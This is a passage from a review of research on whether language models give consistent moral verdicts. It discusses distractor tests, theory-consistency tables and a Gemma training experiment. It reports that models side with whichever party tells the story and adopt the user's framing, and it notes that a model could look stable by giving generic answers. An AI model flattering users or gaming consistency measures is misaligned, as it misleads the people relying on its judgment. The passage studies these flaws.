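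*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with the distractors it adds, since it cannot guarantee that they are irrelevant on every moral view. A paired test is most informative when nearly every moral view agrees about whether the verdict should change, as in the marathon example.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, but only for irrelevant changes. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added unrelated stories, extra details or old chat conversations, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the originals. Similarity averaged 0.80 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, although the number of features listed often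 changed.

Kilov and colleagues warn that a model that produced the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this. A model with one list for everything would score as high on unrelated cases as on edited ones, but lists for two unrelated cases had a similarity of only 0.57 to 0.69. Unrelated cases are easy to tell apart, though, so a model could pass this test and still fail to distinguish shaming a man from shaving him.

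### One theory, several cases

A person who accepts an ethical theory should apply it the same way to similar cases. Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models do this with three theories. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, utilitarianism by their consequences for overall well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express.

Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia who has forgotten that her husband is dead, and another about dividing a library budget between busy and small branches. For each scenario and theory, they wrote three prompts, all ending "Is this morally correct?" They never named the theory but argued in its terms, for example by appealing to a duty. They gave the 36 prompts to three open models. The table shows how many pairs of answers within each set of three the researchers judged contradictory.

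| Theory behind the prompts | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

The total is 19 of 108, or 18%. The highest reported rate, 78%, is seven of nine pairs, all from the deontological prompts about the mother.

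Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts within a set were not equivalent. One prompt contains the objection that lying to the mother violates a duty to tell the truth, and another contains the objection that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. The word "this" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, and a deontologist can take both duties seriously.

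The utilitarian prompts about the library differ in facts that matter to utilitarianism. In one, money for small rural branches would do far more good than extra convenience for city users. In another, an even split would reduce total library use. A faithful utilitarian might well recommend different budgets in the two cases, but the researchers counted conflicting answers as inconsistent.

Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In one published example, lying to the mother could be compassionate according to both of Llama's answers. The researchers found a conflict because whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences in one answer, and on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm in the other, but these are similar ideas worded differently.

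A better test would name the theory, hold the facts fixed and vary only the wording. It could then change a fact that matters more to one theory than to another. For example, if the library had promised money to a small branch, a deontological verdict might change, while a utilitarian one should change only if breaking the promise had bad effects.

### Steadier verdicts without better ones

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, published by Google DeepMind in October 2026, tested whether a model's moral judgment improves when it learns to argue better. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that, in each, a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders.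 If its preference changed with the order, the researchers scored the pair as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like those that won.

The model earned rewards for the quality of its arguments, but not directly for consistent or correct verdicts. The researchers also tried putting four chosen examples of good answers in the prompt instead of training the model.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
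|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Moral sycophancy here means siding with whichever party to a conflict tells the story. It is also a kind of inconsistency, because the model tells both sides that they are in the right. The researchers treat it as a measure of validity, but it also shows that one kind of consistency can improve greatly while another barely changes.

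Training also made the model hedge its advice much less. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, the one the user supplies. The results with four examples fit this explanation, since the verdicts were steadiest there and acceptance of the user's framing was by far the greatest.

The framing figures are reliable only for the direction of the change. The tested model scored its own replies, which put the share of untrained replies that accepted the user's framing at 5.2%, but a larger Gemma model scored it at 54.3%. Both sets of scores showed that training increased the rate. The greater steadiness also did not carry over to another task. When the trained model compared the quality of people's arguments, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

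The fables are the only test in the table with agreed right answers, and accuracy on them fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). But finding the moral of a fable partly depends on reading comprehension, so the drop is weak evidence that the model became worse at deciding what people should do. The researchers used one small model and trained it once in each of three ways. All three versions answered more consistently when the options were swapped, but none became meaningfully less sycophantic.

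### Consistency as a precondition

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a model must be internally coherent before it can be aligned with human values. There is a sound argument for the weaker claim that inconsistency limits accuracy. If two wordings of a question deserve the same yes-or-no verdict and a model gives opposite ones, one of those verdicts must be wrong. A model with a flip rate of *f* across such pairs therefore cannot have an accuracy above 1 − *f*/2 on them.

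If the dilemmas have right answers, cutting the Gemma model's flip rate from 14.3% to 6.6% raised this ceiling from about 93% to 97%. It also lowered the minimum possible accuracy, *f*/2, from about 7% to 3%, because each flipped pair contains one right verdict as well as one wrong one.

A model can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. Suppose it labels a harmless act wrong under two wordings, then learns to label it acceptable under one of them. Its accuracy on the pair rises from 0% to 50%, but its flip rate rises from 0% to 100%. A perfectly accurate model would be consistent, but a developer who rejected every update that made the model less consistent would reject this improvement.

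Making two conflicting verdicts agree also requires someone to choose which one to keep. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, make this point about removing biases in general. A treatment with a 90% survival rate also has a 10% mortality rate, and developers could make a model consistent by having it recommend the treatment under both descriptions or under neither. That choice can only be based on medical facts and values. Dentella and colleagues also question whether developers should remove such biases at all, since some are useful in some circumstances. This argument is less persuasive for a bias that reverses a model's advice when the user merely asks the opposite question.

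### Consistency as a training signal

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld makes a more practical case for consistency. People disagree about many philosophical questions, so it is hard to reward a model for answering them correctly. But they often agree that two questions should have the same answer, such as when one paraphrases the other, and a model can write the paraphrases itself. If training a model to answer such pairs consistently also made it reason more carefully, developers would have an inexpensive way to improve its judgment.

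Oesterheld tested whether consistency and competence go together, using 398 reworded critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics. Models scored each critique from 0 to 1, and Oesterheld measured inconsistency as

(*x* − *y*)² / *V*,

where *x* and *y* are a model's average scores for two wordings of a critique and *V* is the variance of its scores across the whole dataset. Dividing by *V* stops a model from looking consistent just because it gives everything nearly the same score. Suppose one model scores two wordings 0.50 and 0.52, and its scores typically vary by only 0.02. Its inconsistency is 1. Another model that scores them 0.40 and 0.50 but typically varies by 0.25 has an inconsistency of only 0.16.

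Across 32 models, those that made more errors tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of 0.38, or 0.19 when Oesterheld included one extreme case. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24 across 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature. For Claude Haiku 3, it was close to zero. A correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in errors, so choosing the most consistent prompt would be a poor way to find the one that produces the fewest errors. Measurement noise probably hides part of the relationship, and none of these tests involved training a model to be consistent.

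The Gemma experiment rewarded argument quality, so it does not refute the proposal. But it shows that verdicts can become steadier without the more careful reasoning Oesterheld hopes for. Rewarding only steadiness under reordering could therefore produce another model that firmly adopts whatever the user assumes.

Dividing by the variance doesn't fully solve the problem of insensitivity either. Oesterheld points out that a model can increase its variance by giving extreme scores. GPT-4o-mini rated most acts in the 30 edited scenarios close to −4 or +4 and hardly reacted to the edits, so it would look very consistent by this measure.

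A reward could also use pairs of cases in which an edit should change the verdict. People who disagree about how bad it is to cheat in a marathon can still agree that running honestly is better, so Oesterheld's reason for trusting paraphrases also applies to these pairs. Delphi was trained for something similar on examples with added context, but crowdworkers had to supply the verdicts. With paired edits, they would only have to check whether the verdict should change and, if so, in which direction.
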